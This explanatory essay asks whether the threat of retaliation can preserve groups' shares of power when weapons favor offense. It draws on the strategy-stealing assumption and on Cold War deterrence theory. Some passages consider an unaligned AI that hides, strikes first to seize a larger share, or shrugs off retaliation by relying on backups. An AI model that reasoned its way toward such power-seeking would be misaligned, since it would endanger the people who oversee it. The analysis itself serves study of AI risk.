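# Can the threat of retaliation replace defense in preserving each group's share of influence?

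## Why would a group rely on retaliation instead of defense?

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by changing what the attacker expects to gain or lose from it. The best-known example is nuclear deterrence. No state can reliably shoot down a large salvo of nuclear missiles, so the nuclear powers rely mainly on the threat of devastating retaliation. Their cities remain vulnerable, but if the theory is right, nobody destroys them because nobody would profit from doing so.

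A similar problem arises in the long-run future of a world with advanced AI, where several groups may compete for power, some of them human and some perhaps consisting of AI systems with their own goals. An argument from 2019 suggests that a group can expect to keep its initial share of the world's power, roughly because any group can compete as well as any other of the same size. Weapons that can destroy resources with far less effort than it takes to protect them are a problem for that argument, and the threat of retaliation is one possible solution.

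### Keeping a share by matching strategies

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considered a world in which humans control 99 percent of resources and unaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its makers intended, controls the other 1 percent. One might hope that, on average across possible outcomes, at least 99 percent of the universe's resources would then end up serving human purposes. That hope depends on what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any plan an unaligned AI might follow to shape the distant future, a human group of about the same size has a corresponding plan that would gain it roughly as much flexible influence.

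Flexible influence means resources and power that the holder can later use for whatever goals it settles on. Examples include money, raw materials, strategic locations, useful technologies and a good reputation. Humans need flexible influence because they have not yet worked out what they ultimately want. A group's share of influence is its flexible influence as a fraction of the total.

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, gives the example of a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI whose only goal is to turn matter into paperclips. The utilitarian can fight and bargain in the same ways as the maximizer. They differ only at the end, when one uses its winnings to make paperclips and the other to promote well-being.

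This assumption is stronger than it sounds. In a long exchange under Christiano's essay, Wei Dai objected that the unaligned AI pursues one fixed final goal, not influence. He argued that an AI serving undecided humans has no such goal to plan toward, so it cannot run the same search for a plan. Christiano answered that the assumption is exactly the claim that good plans for the first AI translate into good plans for the second. He offered it as a premise for other arguments and wanted to find out how it could fail.

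The name "strategy-stealing" also misleads people into thinking that one player watches an opponent and copies the moves. It comes from the mathematics of games, where a strategy-stealing argument shows that the second player in certain games cannot have a guaranteed win. If a winning strategy existed for the second player, the first player could make any opening move and then adopt that strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible. Christiano pictured the humans' AI using whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find its strategy.

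### Taylor's theorem

The assumption is based on a result about unit-sum games that Jessica Taylor proved in 2017. In such a game, every player chooses an action and receives a share of a prize. The shares are never negative and always add up to one, so one player can gain only if others lose. Taylor also required the game to be symmetric, meaning that players who swap actions also swap shares, so no player has a built-in advantage.

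Taylor showed that, for any whole number *k* greater than one, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize on average, whatever the unknown facts about the environment are. The coalition must know its opponents' policy for choosing actions, but it doesn't need to know which action they will end up choosing.

Christiano's numbers fit the proof exactly, with *k* equal to 100. The humans divide their 99 percent into 99 groups, each the size of the AI's 1 percent, and every group follows the AI's policy. If that policy involves chance, each group makes its own independent draw, so the groups may do different things. Counting the AI, 100 groups of equal size are now choosing in the same way, and in a symmetric game none of them can expect more than another. Since the shares add up to one, each group expects a hundredth, so the AI expects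 1 percent and the humans together expect 99 percent.

The guarantee is weaker for coalitions of other sizes. It falls in steps, so a coalition with 60 percent of the players is guaranteed only half the prize, and in some games even a coalition of almost two thirds can get no more than half. A minority is guaranteed nothing. Taylor illustrated this with a game in which everyone names a number from a long list and only those who name the most popular number share the prize. A coalition with 51 percent of the players can pick a number at random, keep it secret and name it together. Outsiders will almost never guess the number, so they will almost never get a share. The guarantee therefore protects a large majority from a small minority, but a group that holds a fifth of the world's power needs another source of security.

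### What destruction does to the argument

Taylor's players divide a prize of fixed size, but real groups can also destroy part of it. Suppose one side holds 1 unit of resources, the other holds 99, and the small side can destroy 98 of those 99 units without losing any of its own. Each side then has 1 unit, so the small side's share has risen from 1 percent to 50 percent even though it gained no resources. The same effect makes an attacker who cares only about shares harder to deter.

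Lukas Finnveden pointed out in a comment on Christiano's essay that Taylor's argument works only if one side's loss is always another's gain, which is not true in the real world. A group that can destroy value can use the threat of doing so to bargain, and Finnveden thought the outcome of such bargaining was unpredictable.

Counting each group's share of what remains after the fighting could save the theorem, since those shares add up to one. The original proof then works if all 100 groups have the same weapon and must decide at the same moment whether to use it. The human groups adopt the AI's policy, including any destruction, and on average keep 99 percent of what remains, but the fighting can leave them with far less than they had before.

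The requirement that everyone act at the same moment matters even more. A commenter on the assumption illustrated this with a duel between two cowboys, Slow-Finger Bob and Fast-twitch Fred. Bob isn't worried, because he plans to steal Fred's strategy and so tie with him. But Fred fires before Bob's gun has left its holster, and Bob realizes only as he falls that the strategy was to shoot first. Faster hands would not help Bob much, because if he waits to see what Fred does, he learns the winning strategy too late to use it.

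Another commenter replied that this confuses two claims. Copying one's opponent may well be a bad strategy, but the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exist, and Bob had one because he could have shot first. This is a correct reading of Christiano, but it is less reassuring as a way to keep one's share. If two evenly matched gunmen both try to shoot first, each can expect to win half the time and so keeps half of the prize on average, but after any actual duel one of them has all of it. The reply also turns the assumption into a recommendation to strike before the other side has done anything.

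The first commenter's further objection is harder to answer. The human counterpart of an AI's surprise attack would be to destroy the AI first with overwhelming force. Humans with 99 percent of the world's resources could presumably do that if they knew that the AI existed and was planning an attack. But a sensible AI would hide. It would know where its opponents were, while they would not know that it existed, so they could not choose the equally good strategy that was available in principle. The commenter guessed that, with present technology, a group with as little as 0.25 percent of the world's resources would have a high chance of victory. He gave no calculation for that figure, but the objection requires only a weapon that lets a small group do enormous damage before the large group can react.

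### When protection costs more than destruction

An offense-dominant weapon makes destroying a resource much cheaper than protecting it. Long-range nuclear missiles are the standard example. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to be sure of destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. The number is so high mainly because a rocket is easiest to hit while its engines are still burning, when it is slow, fragile and in one piece, and an interceptor must be close by to reach it in time. The defender doesn't know where the launch will take place, so it must station interceptors in orbit over the whole planet. The attacker can then fire many missiles from a few places and overwhelm the few interceptors overhead. If the defender waits until the rocket has released its warheads, it can't tell them from decoys and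 must use interceptors on both.

That figure counts interceptors rather than money, and it covers only one kind of defense. But the same essay gives other reasons for the same conclusion. Even by the American government's optimistic estimate, Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, would take three years to build, and a rival could use that time to build more warheads. It could also deliver them by stealth bomber or coastal torpedo, or smuggle them in.

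Advanced AI may lead to more such weapons and let more people use them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned that the spread of AI systems capable of expert hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

Defense can be easier against an attacker who wants to take a resource than against one who only wants to destroy it. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that war in space favors the defender at about 80 percent. Because distances there are vast, whoever reaches a star first can defend it with a small fraction of its resources, while anyone trying to take it must send far more. The commenter conceded that the most efficient large structures may be unable to dodge, in which case protecting them would take a lot of resources. The commenter considered vacuum decay separately. In this hypothetical event, empty space collapses into a different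 state and the collapse spreads, destroying everything it reaches. It would give nobody any resources, but a group with very little might be able to set it off, and the commenter thought it around 40 percent likely that agents in our universe could. These are one person's guesses about remote physics, but the distinction also applies to ordinary property. A group may easily keep thieves away and still have no defense against someone willing to burn the property down.

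### Denial and punishment

A group that lacks the means to protect its resources may still be able to discourage attacks on them. In *Deterrence and Defense*, the political scientist Glenn Snyder (1961) tried to combine these two aims in a single theory and asked how a state should balance them. An article in E-International Relations credits Snyder with the distinction most later writers use between deterrence by denial, which prevents an attack by making it likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment, or retaliatory deterrence, which prevents an attack by threatening to harm the attacker afterwards.

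Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* explains denial with a parked car. The owner fits an anti-theft device, or leaves nothing valuable inside, and the thief moves on to an easier target. An owner who relied on punishment would leave the car unlocked and count on a reputation for hunting thieves down. Swan also mentions cameras, which seem to work partly by punishment, since they do little to stop a break-in but help catch the thief. Relying on punishment saves the price of a lock. But if a thief comes anyway, the owner loses the contents, and catching the thief may not bring them back.

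A threat of punishment also has to leave the other side a better option, because an opponent who expects the same harm either way has no reason to hold back. The article in E-International Relations gives two elements of deterrence: something that makes an adversary expect to lose more from the unwanted act, and an offer, stated or implied, of a different outcome if the adversary refrains.

In nuclear strategy, a first strike is an attack made before the other side attacks, often aimed at its means of striking back. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a first strike and still do unacceptable damage to the attacker. Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, called this the central pillar of nuclear deterrence, because as long as two nuclear powers can credibly maintain it, a first strike by either would be suicidal. Mutual assured destruction,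 or MAD, means that each side has a second-strike capability against the other. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, dates MAD's restraining effect on the great powers to the late 1950s.

MAD requires weapons that can survive a first strike, so a large arsenal is not enough. A thousand missiles in known, unprotected places invite attack, because an enemy that destroys them all no longer has to fear them. A much smaller number may be enough to deter an attack if they are on submarines that nobody can find. During the Cold War, strategists thought of deterrence mainly in terms of nuclear weapons, and denial, the alternative to retaliation, played a secondary role, according to *Beyond deterrence* (2023).

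### Leaving resources undefended

For a group that faces offense-dominant weapons, retaliation is attractive because it is cheaper than defense. Defending every city, factory and data center would be ruinously expensive, whereas a group that relies on retaliation has to protect only enough of its means of retaliation. A submarine at sea can't shield a city, but it ensures that anyone who destroys the city will face retaliation. The group still needs some defense, since the submarine has to survive, but it may be able to afford that much.

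If the threat works, nobody attacks, even though the resources are still easy to attack. The total stock of resources stops shrinking, and striking first no longer brings an advantage. The groups then compete in slower ways, such as trade and research, where matching an opponent's strategy makes sense again. On this view, retaliation could supply what the strategy-stealing assumption lacks when weapons favor offense.

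Christiano did not make this proposal. He listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, and several of them involve destruction. One is that humans are fragile, so an AI that serves them has to keep them alive, while its rival does not. Another is that a group might bargain by threatening to destroy what others value, for instance by threatening extinction. A third is that some groups may be more willing than others to risk ruining everything. He played that one down because he thought extinction much easier to cause on purpose than by accident. When Wei Dai pointed out that some people do want to cause it, Christiano agreed that those who want a barren universe have an advantage. He did not analyze second strikes in the list, or ask whether a victim's ability to hit back would deter such groups. He still concluded that the assumption was mostly true, though the list persuaded one reviewer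 that it was mostly false.

Retaliation can fill the gap only if three conditions hold. Enough of the group's retaliatory forces, and of the people or systems that command them, must survive a first strike. The attacker must believe that the group would carry out its threat, even though the resources it wanted to protect would already be gone. And the attacker must care about the losses it would suffer. A government with cities of its own would probably meet the third condition, but an AI might not. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* described an AI that could accept the destruction of 99 percent of its own side, provided the enemy was gone, because the surviving 1 percent could restore the rest from backups.

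## When does a threat to retaliate prevent an attack?

The three conditions of survival, belief and loss combine into one inequality that compares what an attacker can expect from striking with what it can expect from waiting.

### The attacker's calculation

Suppose that group A is considering a first strike on group B. The strike costs A an amount *I*, whatever happens afterwards. With probability π it disarms B, and A then collects a gain of *V*. If it fails to disarm B, B strikes back and does damage *D*. On average, attacking is therefore worth

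πV − (1 − π)D − I

to A. If A expects neither gain nor loss from leaving B alone, attacking pays whenever this amount is above zero. Setting it equal to zero and solving for *V* gives the break-even gain, the smallest prize that would make the attack worthwhile:

V∗ = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derived this formula to describe a Cold War standoff. Tan took it for granted that a victim with weapons left would use them. A may doubt that, so *D* should be multiplied by the threat's credibility, *c*, which is the probability, in A's eyes, that B would carry it out:

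V∗ = (I + (1 − π)cD) / π

The value of *c* depends on whether B, or an AI acting for it, would still have a reason to strike back after the attack had done its damage. The table gives the break-even gain when the attacker loses 1 by attacking and another 100 if B retaliates.

| Chance that the first strike disarms B (π) | Break-even gain if A is sure B would retaliate (c = 1) | Break-even gain if A thinks it a coin toss (c = 0.5) |
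|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 910 | 460 |

The units are arbitrary, but the proportions matter. If A is 95 percent sure of disarming B, it will attack for a prize worth about a sixteenth of the damage it risks. If A is only 10 percent sure, it will attack only if the prize is worth at least nine times that damage.

More destructive weapons do little to help a group whose forces are easy to destroy. At π = 0.95, doubling the damage from 100 to 200 raises the break-even gain only from about 6 to about 12. B could raise the break-even gain slightly more by increasing its chance of keeping a usable force from 5 percent to 10 percent.

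Tan's formula may overstate how well retaliation deters attacks, because it assumes that A gains nothing unless it disarms B. That is reasonable if A wants to conquer B, but an attacker that only wants B's resources destroyed may achieve its aim even if B hits back. Such an attacker strikes whenever *V* is greater than I + (1 − π)cD. With *c* = 1, the break-even gain at π = 0.1 is 91 instead of 910. However well B hides its weapons, this figure cannot exceed 101, the cost of the attack plus the full damage from retaliation.

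The formula also depends on A being able to avoid the damage by waiting. Tan mainly studies a race in which waiting doesn't prevent the damage. Two rivals compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the cognitive work people do), and if either deploys a system that escapes control, both suffer the same catastrophe. The damage therefore counts equally against deploying and waiting, so even an enormous catastrophe doesn't discourage either side from going first. Retaliation avoids this problem only as long as A believes that B will leave A alone if A holds back.

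### Owning weapons and keeping them

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that having nuclear weapons is not the same as having a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being attacked. A country that matches its enemy's arsenal could still have no weapons left after an attack. A single outmoded bomb dropped from an obsolete plane might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground. According to Wohlstetter, many politicians and strategists in the 1950s missed this distinction and thought that war between nuclear powers had become nearly impossible simply because both sides had the bomb.

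The journalist Richard Rovere imagined a Soviet Union with 10,000 warheads and missiles facing an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten old bombers. Rovere thought that even then only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter pointed out that this assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Even if each bomber had its own base and a shelter that could withstand anything outside the crater of the explosion, its chance of surviving the missiles aimed at it would be about one in a million. A few bombers might be in the air at the time, but they would have to get past an alert air defense. In the formula, π is close to 1, so almost any prize larger than the cost of the attack would justify it.

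Surviving an attack is also only one of six requirements Wohlstetter listed. A retaliatory force must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime. After an attack, enough of it must survive, someone must decide to retaliate and get the order through, and the weapons must have enough fuel to reach enemy territory. They must then penetrate the enemy's air defenses and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. If a force had an 80 percent chance of completing each of the five wartime steps, and the steps were independent, it would succeed only about a third of the time.

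A design that helps with one step can make another harder. Submarines carrying the new Polaris missile would be hard to find, but Wohlstetter thought they would have severe problems receiving orders. Their missiles were also small and fairly inaccurate, which mattered if the enemy had built shelters. He estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000. Good blast shelters would raise the number needed to about 60, and shelters deep in rock might raise it to more than a thousand. An attacker can therefore reduce the damage *D* by building shelters before it strikes.

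Spreading bombers over more bases to protect them would cost the defender far more than it would cost an attacker to destroy them. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, might cost half a billion dollars over five years. If the squadron had no other protection, an enemy missile costing perhaps 16 million dollars could destroy it. Allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the ratio at about ten to one or better in the attacker's favor. Analysts call this a cost-exchange ratio, meaning the amount one side must spend to cancel each unit of the other's spending.

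Offense-dominant weapons make it harder for retaliation to stand in for defense, because they can be aimed at bomber bases as easily as at cities. If the attacker has a tenfold cost advantage against both, a group that can't afford to defend its cities can't afford to defend its deterrent in the same way either. It needs weapons that are much easier to protect than whatever they are meant to deter attacks on. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why such weapons can exist. Bombers and missiles, unlike cities, can be hidden, moved or kept in the air. They also don't need as good a defense, since saving half of a large striking force may be enough for deterrence, while an even chance of saving a city is poor protection.

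### Counting the survivors

Suppose that an attack destroys each of B's launchers with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys all of them is 54 percent for 12 launchers (0.95^12) and about 0.6 percent for 100 (0.95^100). With the costs used above and a fully credible threat, the break-even gain rises from about 87 with 12 launchers to about 17,000 with 100.

On these figures, at least one launcher in a large force is almost certain to survive, even though each launcher is nearly certain to be destroyed. But one launcher may not be enough to do unacceptable damage. On average five of the 100 launchers survive, and if B needs at least five, the attack succeeds 44 percent of the time.

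An attacker can also buy more missiles. Schelling considered a country that needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, where each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, an enemy needs slightly more than 200 to bring it below 100. If it has 400, the enemy must destroy over three quarters of them, which takes more than 800. If it has 800, the enemy needs more than 2,400. The multiple rises because the attacker must destroy a larger share of the missiles, and so must aim more at each one. Schelling concluded that an agreement limiting both sides to a fixed number of missiles might be safer if the number were high, because small-scale cheating would then gain nothing.

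All of these calculations fail if the launchers share a weakness. Suppose the attacker has a new tracking method with a 95 percent chance of finding every launcher and a 5 percent chance of finding none. Each launcher still has a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, but they all survive or are all destroyed together. The attacker disarms B 95 percent of the time whether B has 12 launchers or 1,000, and the break-even gain returns to about 6. An AI system that learned to locate a whole class of launchers could raise π in this way.

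A shared command system can do similar harm. Suppose the 100 launchers are independent again, but the attacker has a 10 percent chance of destroying the system that sends them orders. The chance of disarming B rises from 0.6 percent to about 10.5 percent, and the break-even gain falls from about 17,000 to about 860. Adding launchers barely helps, because π can't fall below 10 percent until B fixes the command system. Wohlstetter saw this danger in all mobile forces, since an enemy could jam their long-distance communications or destroy the centers that sent the messages. B could let crews that lose contact fire on their own authority, but Wohlstetter warned that extreme decentralization makes accidents more likely.

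A group that wants to rely on retaliation therefore benefits from having several kinds of weapon with separate command systems. Launchers are easy to count and to show an opponent, but their number matters less than how many parts of the force would fail independently of one another.

### The fear of being struck first

So far, A has expected to lose nothing by waiting. Wohlstetter thought this assumption could be badly wrong. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered well. If its leaders one day faced defeat in a smaller war, a revolt spreading through their satellite states or an American attack, a surprise attack of their own might seem the smaller risk. In the formula, any loss that A expects from waiting is subtracted from the numerator. If π is 0.5 and A expects to lose 50 by waiting, the break-even gain falls from 102 to 2, so A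 would attack for any gain above 2 even though B's forces are as strong as before.

The most dangerous reason to expect such a loss is the fear that B will strike first. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, worked out how strong that fear must be before it causes an attack. He called the threshold the critical risk:

critical risk = (payoff from no war − payoff from striking first) / (payoff from no war − payoff from being struck first)

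Suppose that A values peace at 0, striking first at −20 and being struck first at −100. A much prefers peace to any war, but it will attack if it thinks the chance that B will attack is above 20 percent, which is A's critical risk. If B moves its weapons to places where most would survive an attack, striking first might be worth −90 to A. A's critical risk would then rise to 90 percent, so it could ignore an ambiguous radar signal.

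Ellsberg used this to criticize a plan to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles could have made a Soviet attack on the United States more likely, even though they would have slightly increased the damage the Soviet Union could expect after a well-planned first strike. Few of them would have survived such a strike, but they would have been very effective if the United States fired first. The Soviet Union would therefore have had more to lose by waiting and more reason to expect an American attack.

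Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides' fears of attack could reinforce each other. In his book, he imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. The table shows Schelling's payoffs for two armed groups in this position, with A's payoff first in each cell.

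| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Both groups do best if neither attacks. But their forces are vulnerable, so if there is a war, each would rather strike first. The side that achieves surprise gets 0.5, and its victim gets −0.5. A should wait if it is confident that B will wait, but attack if it expects B to attack.

Now let *P* be the chance that B attacks even though it shouldn't, for example by accident or because it is irrational. A can expect (1 − P) − 0.5P if it waits and 0.5(1 − P) if it attacks, so waiting is better as long as *P* is below one half. More generally, if a successful surprise attack is worth *h* and its victim gets −*h*, waiting is better as long as *P* is below 1 − *h*. If the forces are so vulnerable that *h* is 0.9, a 10 percent chance of such an attack is enough to remove the advantage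 of waiting. If surprise gains nothing, waiting is better unless B is certain to attack.

Schelling found that the spiral of suspicion adds nothing in this game. If both groups know the basic risks and those risks are below the limit, each can see that the other has no reason to attack, so both wait. If either risk is above the limit, both attack at once. A group can be drawn into war by its rival's unreliability alone. For example, if B has an 80 percent chance of attacking irrationally and A only 20 percent, A attacks to protect itself, and B expects this and attacks too.

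Suspicion can still build up if the groups rely on imperfect warning systems. Such a system may miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. If A becomes more worried about an attack, it will sensibly set its system to react to weaker evidence. This makes A more likely to attack by mistake, so B has reason to make its own system more sensitive, which worries A further. War becomes more likely even though each adjustment is rational.

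The remedy is to make attacking first less valuable, which sometimes requires a group to help its opponent. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Schelling also suggested that Americans should search hard for a way to detect submarines while hoping that no such way existed. If the Soviet Union feared that its deterrent was vulnerable, the United States would have to worry about what the Soviet Union might do.

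Likewise, the duel between the two cowboys was unstable because neither could be sure of firing back. If both had known they would live long enough to return fire with a steady aim, neither would have gained by shooting first.

### Why equal arsenals may or may not be stable

The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito studied how large the two forces have to be. In the model that Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, started from, each side in a missile war chooses how fast to fire and what to aim at. It can choose counterforce targets, meaning the enemy's weapons, or it can aim at cities. A's supply of missiles shrinks for two reasons:

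fall in A's missiles = missiles A fires + (f × missiles B fires at A's missiles)

Here *f* is the average number of missiles that one attacking missile destroys. Casualties in A depend in the same way on how many missiles B fires at A's cities.

The 1974 paper added a delay between launch and impact, during which the victim may fire missiles that would otherwise be destroyed. It also added uncertainty about which silos are already empty. Brito and Intriligator showed that an attacker who targets both weapons and cities will aim at weapons first and switch once to cities. As the war goes on, more silos are empty, so there is less point in hitting them. The victim can exploit the delay by launching as soon as it detects an attack, but then a false alarm could start a war.

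*Perfect Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2000) describes a later version of the model, in which one side deters the other if it could absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable casualties. One side attacks if it could reduce the other's arsenal so far that the casualties from retaliation would be acceptable. Between these thresholds, an opponent may be too strong to attack comfortably but too weak to deter an attack with confidence.

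Whether two equally armed sides deter each other can depend on how many missiles they have, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that a first strike uses all the attacker's missiles, and each destroys half a missile on average. Suppose also that 100 surviving missiles are enough to deter an attack, and that an attacker would accept retaliation by 20 or fewer. If both sides have 300 missiles, the victim of a first strike keeps 150, so each side deters the other. If both have 30, the victim keeps only 15, so either side would accept the retaliation from an attack. Each knows this about the other, which makes it urgent to strike first. If both have 100, the victim keeps 50, which is between the two thresholds.

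Equality isn't necessary for deterrence either. If *f* is 0.5, A has 400 missiles and B has 300, B still has 100 left after an attack, which is just enough. In general, B needs 100 missiles plus *f* times the number that A has. When *f* is 0.5, B therefore always needs more than half as many missiles as A. If B hides its missiles so well that *f* is only 0.01, it needs just 200 against A's 10,000. A small group can therefore deter a much larger one with a small arsenal only if its missiles are very hard to destroy.

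But if each missile can destroy one or more enemy missiles on average, a first strike between equal arsenals leaves the victim with no missiles, however many both sides build. Missiles that carry several warheads can make this possible. According to Zagare and Kilgour, most theorists in this tradition opposed such missiles and more accurate delivery systems because they make striking first more attractive.

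Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, concluded that both arms races and disarmament can lead to war or to peace, depending on where they begin and end. In the example, two sides become safer if they build up from 30 missiles each to 300, and less safe if they cut from 300 to 30. Getting rid of every missile would make a missile war impossible, but both sides would have to pass through the dangerous region first.

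These conclusions are only as good as the assumptions behind them. Thomas Mayer changed the conditions for attack and deterrence and got different results about arms races. Intriligator and Brito (1986) replied, in *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model*, that a theoretical model's results depend on what it assumes. One assumption is especially important here. Zagare and Kilgour note that the model takes each side's wish to attack for granted and varies only the harm it would suffer by attacking. The model contains nothing like *V*, so two neighbors with no quarrel count as on the brink of war if their arsenals are small.

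That may be why the model predicts more danger than there was historically. Kugler and Zagare (1990), in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, pointed out that the Soviet Union did not attack China while China's nuclear force was small, even though they were bitter rivals. Satisfaction with the existing order might explain American restraint toward the Soviet Union, but they found it hard to accept as the reason for Soviet restraint toward China. They thought the model could at best attribute that restraint to luck.

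Another possibility is that an attacker needs less discouragement than the model requires. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) simulated attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. China's ability to retaliate was far from assured, which suggests that its leaders set a very low standard for effective deterrence. The break-even formula gives one reason a low standard might work. An attacker with a 50% chance of disarming its victim breaks even only if the prize is worth slightly more than the damage it risks, and few prizes are worth the loss of several cities.

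But some doubt about whether a first strike would succeed isn't always enough to deter one. Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, argued that China relied on keeping its enemies unsure that a strike would succeed completely, and that they had to be unsure enough to be deterred. As evidence, Wu cited the Soviet Union's nuclear threats against China in 1969. The two superpowers began to credit China with some ability to retaliate only after it deployed a new medium-range missile in the mid-1970s.

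The π in the formula is the attacker's own estimate, so deterrence depends on the attacker's doubt, not the victim's. Wohlstetter complained that some military writers took comfort from the general uncertainty of nuclear war, as though it affected both sides equally. An attacker knows how many missiles it has and how accurate they are, and it can study its victim for years and choose when to strike. A victim that doesn't know whether its forces would survive has no reason to think the attacker is equally unsure.

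### What "rational" has to mean

Deterrence theorists usually assume that the attacker is rational. The inequality requires only that the attacker perceive the costs of an attack, care about them, and control its own forces. An attacker can meet these conditions without having good sense or moderate aims.

To perceive the costs, the attacker has to know that retaliation is possible and have some idea of how bad it would be, so a secret deterrent doesn't work. To care about them, the attacker must lose something that matters by its own standards. An opponent with repugnant or bizarre goals can still meet this condition. For example, a paperclip maximizer would have a reason to hold back if retaliation would leave it with fewer paperclips. But an AI with good enough backups would put *D* close to zero, so the threat would fail even if the AI were rational.

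An attacker's attitude to risk also affects whether a threat deters them. Tan's attackers are risk-neutral, so they care only about the average result. Ellsberg measured payoffs on a scale that reflects how the decision-maker feels about gambles, so his scale can represent an attacker who would give up a good chance of victory to avoid a small chance of ruin. Such an attacker is easier to deter than the numbers above suggest, and one who enjoys a gamble is harder to deter.

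Some theorists have applied the assumption of rationality inconsistently. They argued that spreading nuclear weapons to more countries would help keep the peace, since any rational government would fear retaliation. According to Zagare and Kilgour, they made an exception for "crazy states" and irrational leaders. But these theorists had assumed that all states are rational and have similar motives, so they couldn't use their theory to identify which states to exclude.

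The third requirement, control, is easy to overlook because the models treat each side as a single player. Ellsberg warned that even when the payoffs favor waiting, an attack might result from an impulsive decision, poor coordination or subordinates acting without permission. Schelling thought this was true even of orderly governments with cool-headed leaders. The people who take part in a decision differ in their values and their estimates of the enemy. In a crisis, the outcome may depend on who happens to be in the room, or on an officer with delegated authority who makes a different choice than the president would have. B's threat can influence such people only if they know about it and have time to consider it before they act.

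## Does retaliation deter an attacker who wants a larger share?

So far, *D* has stood for the damage retaliation would do to the attacker, with no unit specified. Writers on nuclear strategy usually measure it in cities, factories or lives. The strategy-stealing assumption is about shares of influence, and if the attacker cares only about its share, *D* can be zero even when the retaliation is devastating.

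### Heavy losses and unchanged shares

Suppose A holds 60 units of resources and B holds 40. A destroys 90 percent of B's resources, and B retaliates by destroying 90 percent of A's. That leaves A with 6 units and B with 4. Both have suffered a catastrophe, but their shares of the total are still 60 and 40 percent.

Deterrence needs an outcome that both sides want to avoid. Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that it requires common interest as well as conflict, and that it doesn't apply when the two sides' interests are completely opposed. The common interest can be as limited as that of two drivers who disagree about who should go first but both want to avoid a collision. Schelling thought that interests would be completely opposed only in a war of complete extermination, because in other conflicts "winning" means doing well by one's own standards rather than doing better than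 the adversary.

In a unit-sum game, however, a player can do better only if someone else does worse, so no outcome is worse for everyone than another. Two players in such a game therefore have no shared disaster to fear. A shared disaster would make deterrence possible, but Taylor's theorem, which the proposal also relies on, would no longer apply because it requires unit-sum payoffs.

The calculation is different for an attacker that wants a larger share. Suppose A has 60 units of resources and B has 40. If A disarms B and destroys 90 percent of B's resources, A has 60 units to B's 4, and A's share rises to 94 percent. If A fails to disarm B and both lose 90 percent, A's share stays at 60 percent. Apart from the resources A spends on the attack, failure doesn't reduce its share, so even a small chance of disarming B may be enough to justify attacking. If B hides its weapons better, A is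 less likely to gain, but retaliation still doesn't reduce A's share.

The assumption of equal damage is also optimistic, because B can retaliate only with the weapons that survive A's first strike. If those weapons destroy only 80 percent of A's resources, A has 12 units left and B has 4, so A's share rises to 75 percent even though B carried out its threat.

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* describes a dispute between structural realists, who suppose that states care largely about relative gains, and neoliberal institutionalists, who suppose that states focus on absolute gains. A group might care about its share because it wants to be ahead. Finnveden's comment, *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, includes groups that actively want others to have less. Alternatively, a group might want as many resources as possible in the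 long run and believe that the total is fixed, so that it can gain only by taking a larger share. These two kinds of attacker behave alike in the 60–40 example, but they react differently to a war that would permanently shrink the total.

### What bystanders change

The example includes only the two combatants, so the arithmetic below adds the rest of the world. It is an original illustration, not a result from the literature.

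Let the attacker, the victim and the bystanders hold shares *a*, *b* and *k*, which add up to one. The attack destroys a fraction *d* of the victim's resources, and retaliation destroys a fraction *r* of the attacker's. The bystanders lose nothing. The attacker then has a(1 − r) units out of the 1 − ar − bd that remain, so its new share is

a(1 − r) / (1 − ar − bd)

This is less than *a* when 1 − r is less than 1 − ar − bd, which is the same as saying that r(1 − a) is greater than bd. Since 1 − a equals b + k, the attacker's share falls only if

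r > bd / (b + k)

The right-hand side is the fraction of everyone else's resources that the attack destroys. The attacker's share therefore falls only if the attacker loses a larger fraction of its resources than the rest of the world does. If there are no bystanders, *k* is zero and the condition becomes r > d, so retaliation has to do proportionally more damage than the attack did.

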